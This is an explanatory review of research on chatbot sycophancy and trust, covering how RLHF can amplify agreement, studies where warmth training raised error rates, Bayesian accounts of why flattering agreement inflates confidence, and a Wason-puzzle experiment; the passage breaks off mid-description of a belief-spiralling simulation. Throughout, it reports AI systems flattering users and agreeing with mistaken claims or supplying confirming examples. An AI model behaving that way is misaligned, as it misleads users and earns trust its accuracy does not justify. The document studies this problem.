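# Does agreeable conversational AI make people trust it more than it deserves?

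## What agreeable AI, trust, reliance and manipulation are

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Their answers tend to please the person who asked. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with, validates or flatters a user more than the facts or the user's own interests justify. They have been studying whether sycophancy leads people to trust chatbots more than they should.

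One ordinary exchange can illustrate most of these terms. A woman tells a chatbot that she shouted at her flatmate, who had left the kitchen filthy an hour before guests arrived, and that they have not spoken for three days. She asks whether she was right. The chatbot replies that her anger was completely understandable, that she obviously takes great care of her home, and that she was right. She feels better and decides to wait for the flatmate to apologise.

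### Agreement, praise and warmth

The reply combines agreement with her position, praise for her as a person, and a warm tone. People would ordinarily call the whole reply "agreeable", but each of the three can occur without the others. "Yes, the flatmate broke an agreement" agrees with her without praise or warmth. "You have described this more fairly than most people would, but shouting was wrong" praises her but disagrees with her. "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable evening, and I think you owe your flatmate an apology" is warm but neither praises her nor agrees with her.

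Agreement is sycophantic only when it is undeserved, and the woman may have been right. The measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. Other researchers use the word more loosely. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) call a chatbot sycophantic if it actively affirms the user's views, whether or not the affirmation is deserved. Both definitions are awkward to apply to quarrels, because the chatbot has only one side of the story and there is no definitive answer to check against.

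The components are also distinct inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave language models simple sums and factual questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. They varied whether the user's stated answer was right and whether the reply contained praise. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activity as it wrote increased that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the behaviour, while the other behaviours barely changed. Praise had its own pattern, and agreement with a false claim had a different pattern from agreement with a true one, although the two kinds of agreement can be worded identically.

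People who read chatbot conversations make similar distinctions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 participants across three studies to rate a chatbot's replies to somebody else. The ratings fell into clusters that the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In the two studies that used the finished scale, readers who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. Readers who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25), and uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. But these participants were onlookers, and compliments may have a different effect on the person who receives them.

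Warmth and agreement are separable but connected. In the experiments in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training a model to be warmer also made it less reliable and more sycophantic, and wrong answers increased more when the user had stated a belief. But more agreement does not always make a reply seem warmer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated critical replies the least warm, but their warmth ratings levelled off as the replies became more validating.

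This matters when interpreting experiments because a chatbot told to "be sycophantic" may change in several ways at once. Some researchers guard against this. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their affirming and neutral chatbots identical instructions on tone, so that only the response to the user's views differed. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, independently varied whether the chatbot was complimentary and whether it shifted to agree with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scores agreement and flattery separately.

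### Trust, reliance and what can go wrong with them

In a 2004 review of how people use automated machines, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this sense, the woman trusts the chatbot if she expects it to judge her quarrel well when a friendship depends on the answer. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, in this case the chatbot's actual ability to judge such quarrels, regardless of how she feels about it. Both trust and trustworthiness depend on the purpose, so a chatbot can deserve trust about recipes but very little about an argument when it has heard only one side.

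Reliance is behaviour, in this case her waiting for an apology. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but someone awake at two in the morning may follow a chatbot's advice despite serious doubts because nobody else is there to ask. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires ("I can trust the responder" is one of the items that Rehani and colleagues used) and reliance by observing what people choose or do.

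Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness for the purpose at hand. The woman overtrusts the chatbot if she thinks its verdict is impartial, when it would have sided with whichever flatmate was typing. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. She overrelies if she owes her flatmate an apology but waits for one instead because the chatbot sided with her.

Trust also has causes, and it counts as earned when the system's trustworthiness produces it and as unearned when tone, praise or agreement does.

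Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot is persuading the woman if it lays out her flatmate's likely point of view so that she will consider apologising. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Praise for her fairness would be manipulative if it influenced her by making her stop asking whether she had been fair.

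### How researchers express the size of an effect

Experiments usually compare people who used a more agreeable chatbot with people who used a less agreeable one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot and then rate the support they had received. For emotional support, d was 0.54. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the affirming group gave a higher rating than about 71% of the neutral group. For practical information, d was 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from no difference.

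That study was also preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded what they would measure and how they would analyse it before collecting data. A team that measures twenty outcomes will probably find one that differs by chance, and without a prior record it can present that outcome as the one it set out to test. Preregistration guards against this, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen measure.

### Why models become agreeable

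A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Much of its manner comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes. People rank several answers to the same prompt. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answers people will like, and scores new answers accordingly. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The process therefore rewards what raters seem to like, and it rewards accuracy only as far as raters notice and value it. The paper cites experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

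A slight lean among raters can grow in training, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the most common kind of reward model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

In an invented example, raters choose between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user, and they pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, idealised training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(β × 0.41), where β is how strongly training favours high scores. A model that agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training would do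 so 39% of the time at β = 1 and 77% at β = 5. If raters preferred corrections instead, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. For each of many questions containing such a mistake, they generated 64 answers of each kind and had the models score them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had the chatbot write many drafts and kept the one with the top score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

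The early evidence about raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, then looked for its source in 15,000 of the human comparisons of answers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had collected for training. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a person preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

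In a further test, the team wrote up 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer endorsing each one beside an answer that explained the mistake. People usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, the test mostly measured their ability to tell a good argument from a convincing bad one, rather than a taste for being agreed with. The reward model behind Claude 2 did worse. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, and above a fully explained correction almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions.

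Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrowed the account by finding that much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. They graded answers from three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries.

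The exception is directly relevant to the quarrel in the kitchen. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, although the collections differ in many other ways.

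Even if human raters prefer agreeable answers only slightly on average, their ratings could still make a model sycophantic, because training can amplify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, so it is unknown how much sycophancy these collections would produce. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

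Inappropriate agreement can also come from AI models, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of human raters to grade responses. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them. They then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values that seemed likely to cause problems. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the criteria emphasised the value and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

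### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Alphabet figures reported in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people use both, so the totals do not add up to 2.2 billion individuals. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a chatbot or similar system in the past week. A Pew Research Center survey, summarised in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The gap between the surveys suggests that both numbers are rough.

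There are fewer figures on personal advice. Among the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 43% used these systems for major decisions and 24% used them to rehearse personal encounters. Nearly half said a chatbot had played some part in managing a medical condition. Ibrahim and colleagues cite estimates that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults use chatbots for personal support.

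### The question in its exact form

Higher trust in an agreeable chatbot does not prove harm. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated their trust in an ordinary chatbot at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version designed to be objective. If the ordinary chatbot had also been more accurate, the extra trust might have been entirely deserved. The important question is whether agreeableness raises people's trust in an AI system, or their reliance on it, while the system's accuracy stays the same or falls.

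## How earned trust differs from unearned trust

Two people can trust a chatbot equally for different reasons. One has checked its answers for months and found them good, and the other likes the way it talks. Both would get the same score on a trust questionnaire, so testing whether agreeableness produces undeserved trust requires a way to identify what caused the trust.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call earned trust "warranted". They define a user's trust as earned if it would change when the system's real ability to do what the user expects changed, and as unearned if it would stay the same.

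Their example is a prediction tool with a polished interface. A large budget tends to pay for both good design and a good model, so polished tools may well be more accurate on average. But if an engineer secretly damaged the model and left the interface unchanged, someone who trusted the tool for its design would go on trusting it, while someone who trusted it because its predictions came true would stop as the predictions failed.

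Praise, like the interface, can make people trust a chatbot without showing that its judgment is good. The chatbot told the woman in the kitchen quarrel how well she looks after her home, and it could have written that even if it were unable to judge a quarrel. If she trusts its verdict because of the compliment, she would still trust a much worse model that gave her the same compliment.

Agreement is harder to classify, because a good judge of quarrels would also have told the user she was right if she was. Trust that comes from the chatbot's agreement can be earned if the chatbot would have answered differently had she been wrong, because its agreement then reflects its judgement. If it sides with whoever is typing, its agreement doesn't reflect its judgement.

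Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a system can earn trust. The user may follow its reasoning and find it sound, as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Or the user may rely on evidence of how well it performs, such as a long record of correct diagnoses, an expert's opinion or a published test. The first way is risky with an agreeable chatbot. Reasoning justifies trust only if it produced the answer, and a chatbot that starts from the user's conclusion can still give reasons the user will find sound.

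### What people trust a chatbot to do

Whether trust is earned depends on what a person is trusting the AI to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call the "contract", whether or not it is written down. Warmth can therefore justify trust under one contract but not another. If a lonely man wants only kind company from a chatbot, its warm replies give him good reason to trust it for that, but no reason to trust what it tells him about his blood pressure tablets.

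Jacovi and colleagues think that trust requires having something to lose, and that asking people whether they trust a model's answer to a trivial question therefore does not measure trust. Many short experiments on chatbots are open to this objection.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report, distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do the job, from alignment trust, the belief that it acts in the user's interest. In its example, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend and lets it book holidays. The assistant may be superb at finding flights, which would justify the user's competence trust, but the alignment trust is misplaced because the developer designed the assistant to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment.

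According to the same report, friendliness mainly encourages alignment trust. Human-like behaviour makes an assistant seem friendly and familiar, and people form emotional ties with it and come to see it as sharing their interests and values. This can happen even when they know it is a machine. Agreement probably adds to the confusion, because people can mistake an assistant that agrees with them for one that serves their interests. A chatbot that takes the woman's side against her flatmate seems loyal, although she may be better off hearing that she should apologise.

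In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue that an assistant deserves trust only if it is both competent and aligned, which in turn requires a developer who is both. Unlike Jacovi and colleagues, they mostly call trust "justified" when the user's evidence gives good reason for it. A user can therefore be justified in trusting an assistant that, by bad luck, does not deserve it.

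Questionnaires can measure the two kinds of trust separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant built into Reddit, uses separate items for whether the assistant has the user's best interests in mind, is honest and is highly capable. A single question about "trust" would not show which of these beliefs a compliment had changed.

People may also see an adviser as aligned with them when it disagrees with their choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 participants, then showed each participant eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for reasons the participant cared less about. Another used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite option. The third recommended the favoured option and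 based its argument on the participant's values.

When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended against the option they were thought to favour (40% of choices). It led the adviser that matched only their decision by 10 points and the one that matched both by 8. The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and they chose no adviser 38% of the time when the task was to act on their behalf. The study measured preferences among advisers rather than trust, and it inferred which option people favoured from their values, but it suggests that a chatbot can appeal to people without endorsing their decisions.

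### A test, and why it needs degrees

Jacovi and colleagues turn their definition into a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The amount by which trust changes indicates how far it was earned.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers from 2012 to 2022. Among the papers that asked people about their trust, the most common method was to set a system's reliability at several levels and check whether trust ratings rose and fell with it. In one experiment, participants used a system whose reliability dropped from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%.

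The amount of change is essential because, read literally, the definition counts nearly all trust as earned. It requires only that some possible change in the system would change the trust. If the chatbot in the quarrel began to answer in gibberish, the woman would stop trusting it, however much she had enjoyed its compliments. Her trust would therefore count as earned, even though that failure almost never happens. Jacovi and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no classification is unrealistic, since trust comes in degrees.

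The test is more useful if the system changes by a realistic amount. In an invented example, two groups each rate their trust at 80 out of 100 in a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The experimenters then lower its accuracy to 70%. After a week, one group's trust has fallen to 62 and the other's to 77. The first group lost 0.9 points of trust for each percentage point of accuracy, and the second lost 0.15. Trust was partly earned in both groups, but much more so in the first.

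But a small change in trust does not prove that charm caused the trust, because people cannot react to errors they never discover. Someone who asks about a friend's motives, for example, may never learn whether the answer was right. To show that charm causes trust, experimenters must also vary charm while holding accuracy fixed, and the most informative designs vary both.

### Hard cases

Suppose an assistant is reliable, but people trust it only because it is charming. Their trust is unearned by the causal definition, even though, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, the assistant does what they trust it to do. Problems arise when the developer replaces the model with a worse one, or when users move on to questions it handles badly, because the assistant is still charming and they keep trusting it.

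This case also shows that unearned trust differs from overtrust. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when its level matches the system's trustworthiness, and they accept that appropriate trust need not be warranted. Trust can also respond to the right cause and still be excessive, as when someone's trust rises and falls with a chatbot's accuracy but is always 20 points too high. Researchers who find unearned trust in an experiment therefore need further evidence to establish overtrust.

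People often trust virtual assistants highly from the start, before seeing how well they perform. This trust can still be earned if it depends indirectly on performance. A new user may have a friend who has relied on the chatbot for a year, or may have read an independent test. If the chatbot had performed worse, the friend would have complained, the test scores would have been lower, and the new user would have trusted it less. Trust that comes from advertising or the chatbot's fluent prose has no such link to performance. Most new users presumably have both kinds of trust and may be unable to tell them apart.

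Agreement is evidence that an opinion is right when it comes from a competent and independent adviser. If a radiologist sees a fracture on a scan, and a colleague who has not heard that opinion sees one too, the first radiologist should become more confident of the diagnosis. The first radiologist can also reasonably think slightly better of the colleague, since a poor reader of scans would agree less often. A chatbot that hears the user's opinion before giving its own may be as competent as the colleague, but it is not clearly independent.

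### Measuring what people do with advice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured people's reliance on AI advice. They warn that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without relying on it any more appropriately.

How often people follow an AI's advice doesn't show whether their trust is earned, because the advice may be right or wrong. Three measures account for this. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. The third measure is the difference between the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice, which shows how well they tell the two apart.

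In another invented example, someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that is right on 70 and wrong on 30. The same person might behave as follows with a plain version and an agreeable version of equal accuracy:

| | Plain version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
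| Follows wrong advice (overreliance) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Gap between following right and wrong advice | 50 points | 10 points |
| Correct final answers | 77 | 69 |

With the agreeable version, the person becomes less selective about which advice to follow and gets eight fewer answers right. Someone who checks only how often the person follows correct advice would miss this, because that rate rises.

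An experiment with real participants shows that a combined score for appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, they found no sign that explanations helped people tell them apart. In one of the comparisons, participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

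A further problem is that someone who follows advice may have held the same view already. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered once on their own, saw the advice and then answered again. This allows two finer measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas. Both use only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right:

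Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

For numerical estimates, researchers can instead use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move their answer towards the AI's.

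Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both leave out the typical harm from sycophancy, in which the user starts out wrong, the chatbot agrees and the user stays wrong. These finer measures only count cases where the user and the chatbot initially disagreed. The simple overreliance rate includes cases where they agreed, but it cannot show whether the chatbot made any difference, since the user might have stayed wrong anyway. Researchers who study sycophancy therefore need a comparison group that received a correction or no advice, and it helps to record how confident people were before and after.

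### Is friendliness a sign of reliability?

Trusting a chatbot for its friendliness would be reasonable, as with the polished interface, if friendly systems were usually the reliable ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making models friendlier changes their accuracy. Their *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, is the journal version of the 2025 work on warmth training.

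The team used five models from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen and GPT-4o. They selected 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies. Human raters found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

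The researchers then gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers, 500 each on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, and the pattern held for all five models. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages for plain questions.

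The gap grew when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, a situation in which people might most want a kind reply. The warm models' error rate was then 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no clear difference, and expressing admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

To test sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. Both kinds of model then made more errors, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already about 7 points worse without the false belief, so roughly 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user. When the question included both a false belief and an expression of emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

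Further training can damage a model whatever its style, so the team ran four checks:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Length.** The warm models wrote shorter answers, and shorter answers contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
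- **Cold training.** The researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- **Instructions.** Telling those three models to be warm, without retraining them, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

The cold training is the most persuasive check because it used the same conversations and a similar procedure. However, the researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

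*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth explains the drop in accuracy. The researchers built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, in which models were trained on the original replies with no change of tone. On three small models, this neutral training did at least as much damage as warm training. One model's score on mathematics problems fell by 27 points after neutral training and 23 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies.

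The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues retrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on about ten times as many conversations as the *Nature* study used. The *Nature* study's cold training used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the only model in that study that lost general ability was also the smallest. Retraining itself may explain much of the damage in small models without explaining the gap between warm and cold versions of larger ones.

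The newer study also found that warmth did some harm to honesty, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. Training on uniformly warm replies lowered honesty scores by 9 to 23 points in all three models, even with the better-matched examples. When Shi and colleagues varied the tone to suit the task, using warmth for emotional support and directness for mathematics, two models lost 6 to 8 points and the third gained 20.

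Their experiments with instructions gave less consistent results. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply cut its score on general knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. The same instruction halved a small Llama model's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt helped it to reason. Because the effects vary this much between models and tasks, a user cannot infer from a chatbot's warm tone that its answers are accurate.

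## Why agreement can raise confidence without adding evidence

Suppose the woman in the kitchen quarrel is 60% sure that she was right, and she asks an honest adviser who judges such quarrels correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 people in her position, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The adviser agrees with 48 of the 60 and, by mistake, with 8 of the 40. So 48 of the 56 people the adviser agrees with were right, and if the adviser agrees with her, her confidence should rise to about 86%.

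A flatterer agrees with all 100 people, of whom 60 were right. The flatterer's agreement should therefore leave her confidence at 60%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if she is right / chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Agreement from the honest adviser multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives odds of 6 and a confidence of 86%. Agreement from the flatterer multiplies them by 1, so her confidence should stay at 60%. But if she mistakes the flatterer for the honest adviser, her confidence will also rise to 86%. If the flatterer agrees three times and she treats each agreement as independent, her odds will reach 96 and her confidence about 99%, with no more evidence than she had at the start.

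Counting three agreements as three separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake even with an honest chatbot, because a chatbot asked the same question three times will mostly repeat its answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this error "correlation neglect" and cites several experiments in which people made it.

Many real chatbots probably fall between the two advisers. If a chatbot flatters half the time and judges honestly the other half, it agrees with 90% of the people who are right and 60% of those who are wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 69%. But if it told her she was wrong, her confidence should fall to 27%, as it would with the honest adviser, because the chatbot disagrees only when it is judging honestly.

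She could make these adjustments only if she knew what kind of adviser she had. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and the vast majority could not tell the chatbots' styles apart. Many of those who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions.

### How agreement builds trust in the adviser

Agreement can also make her trust the chatbot more, and it does so faster the more confident she is in her own opinions. Say she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. On a question where she is 60% sure of her own answer, she should expect the chatbot to agree with her 56% of the time if it is good and 50% of the time if it is guessing. One agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is good, but ten in a row, on different questions, raise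 the probability from 50% to 76%. If she feels 90% sure each time, the same ten agreements raise it to 98%.

The trust a user gains from a chatbot's agreement is unearned if the chatbot would have agreed anyway. A long run of agreement should make her suspicious. If she is 60% sure of each answer, an adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with her ten times in a row in only about 3 cases in 1,000. But she will draw that conclusion only if she has considered that the chatbot might be flattering her.

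*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models how trust develops over a long time, though in news sources rather than chatbots. People in the model never learn the truth about any story, so they judge each source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. A small bias in that reasoning can then produce a large error in trust.

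The amplification happens because people's own reasoning is usually a poor guide to distant events. If a reader's hunches had a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, for example, even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with those hunches. A worthless source that shared enough of the reader's slant to reach the same correlation would look perfect too. Gentzkow and colleagues found that people in this position can trust like-minded sources more than accurate neutral ones, and can become overconfident in their own reasoning. Reading a wider range of sources does not necessarily help. A sycophantic chatbot can gain this kind of trust more easily than a partisan newspaper, because it can pick up the user's slant from the question instead of having to share it already.

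Even so, agreement is not always the best way for a company to make its chatbot look good. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a chatbot that gives numerical estimates. A well-informed chatbot relies less on what the user already believed, so its estimates tend to be further from what the user expects, and a user who understands this treats surprising estimates as a sign of competence. If users check all answers equally often, a company with a weak model does best by exaggerating its estimates. Sycophancy works better when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, because an agreeable error is then less likely to be caught.

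### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can mislead without saying anything false if it chooses examples that fit the user's guess. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe this mathematically and then test it on people.

In the model, a user has some evidence and several possible explanations for it. She tells the chatbot one explanation, chosen with a probability equal to her belief in it. An unbiased chatbot ignores her choice and shows her examples from the real world, and over time her beliefs move towards the explanation that best fits the truth. A sycophantic chatbot produces the kind of examples she would see if her explanation were true. She doesn't know this, so she treats the examples as unbiased when she updates her beliefs.

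Batista and Griffiths prove that the sycophantic example doesn't change belief in each explanation when averaged over many users. For example, if 100 users all think explanation A is 60% likely and B is 40% likely, about 60 will tell the chatbot A and 40 will tell it B. The chatbot then keeps sending each user examples that fit the explanation they gave. Eventually about 60 users are nearly certain of A and 40 are nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still about 60%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing about which explanation is right.

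The experiment adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number rises by two". Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received a new sequence before the next round. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and assigned each to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Of those people, 504 gave a final guess.

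| Version of the chatbot | How it chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Took them from a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Fitted the true rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Had no instructions about sequences, but praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Fitted both the true rule and the guess | 8.4% |
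| Default | Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The random sequences may have helped more than the deliberately disconfirming ones because a sequence that disconfirms one wrong guess can still fit others. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "rises by two" but fits "rises in equal steps".

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. The default chatbot's effect on confidence was fairly small (Cohen's d = 0.24). Its main fault was not producing the doubt that unbiased examples would have caused.

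Only the agreeable version was told to make people feel intelligent, but its users found the rule at least as often as users of the default chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than compliments did.

The result has some weaknesses. The fivefold difference comes from an exploratory comparison. The researchers had predicted a difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, and those who left may have been the ones who were stuck. Even if they all counted as failures, the random group's success rate would still be roughly a quarter. The puzzle has low stakes, and it favours the theory because the true rule is broader than most guesses, so examples that fit a narrow guess can never reveal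 the error. The study measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the chatbot.

### Spiralling belief in simulated users

Batista and Griffiths' participants saw only two new sequences each. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds, prompted by reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with chatbots. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

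1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so with a probability of 70%.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
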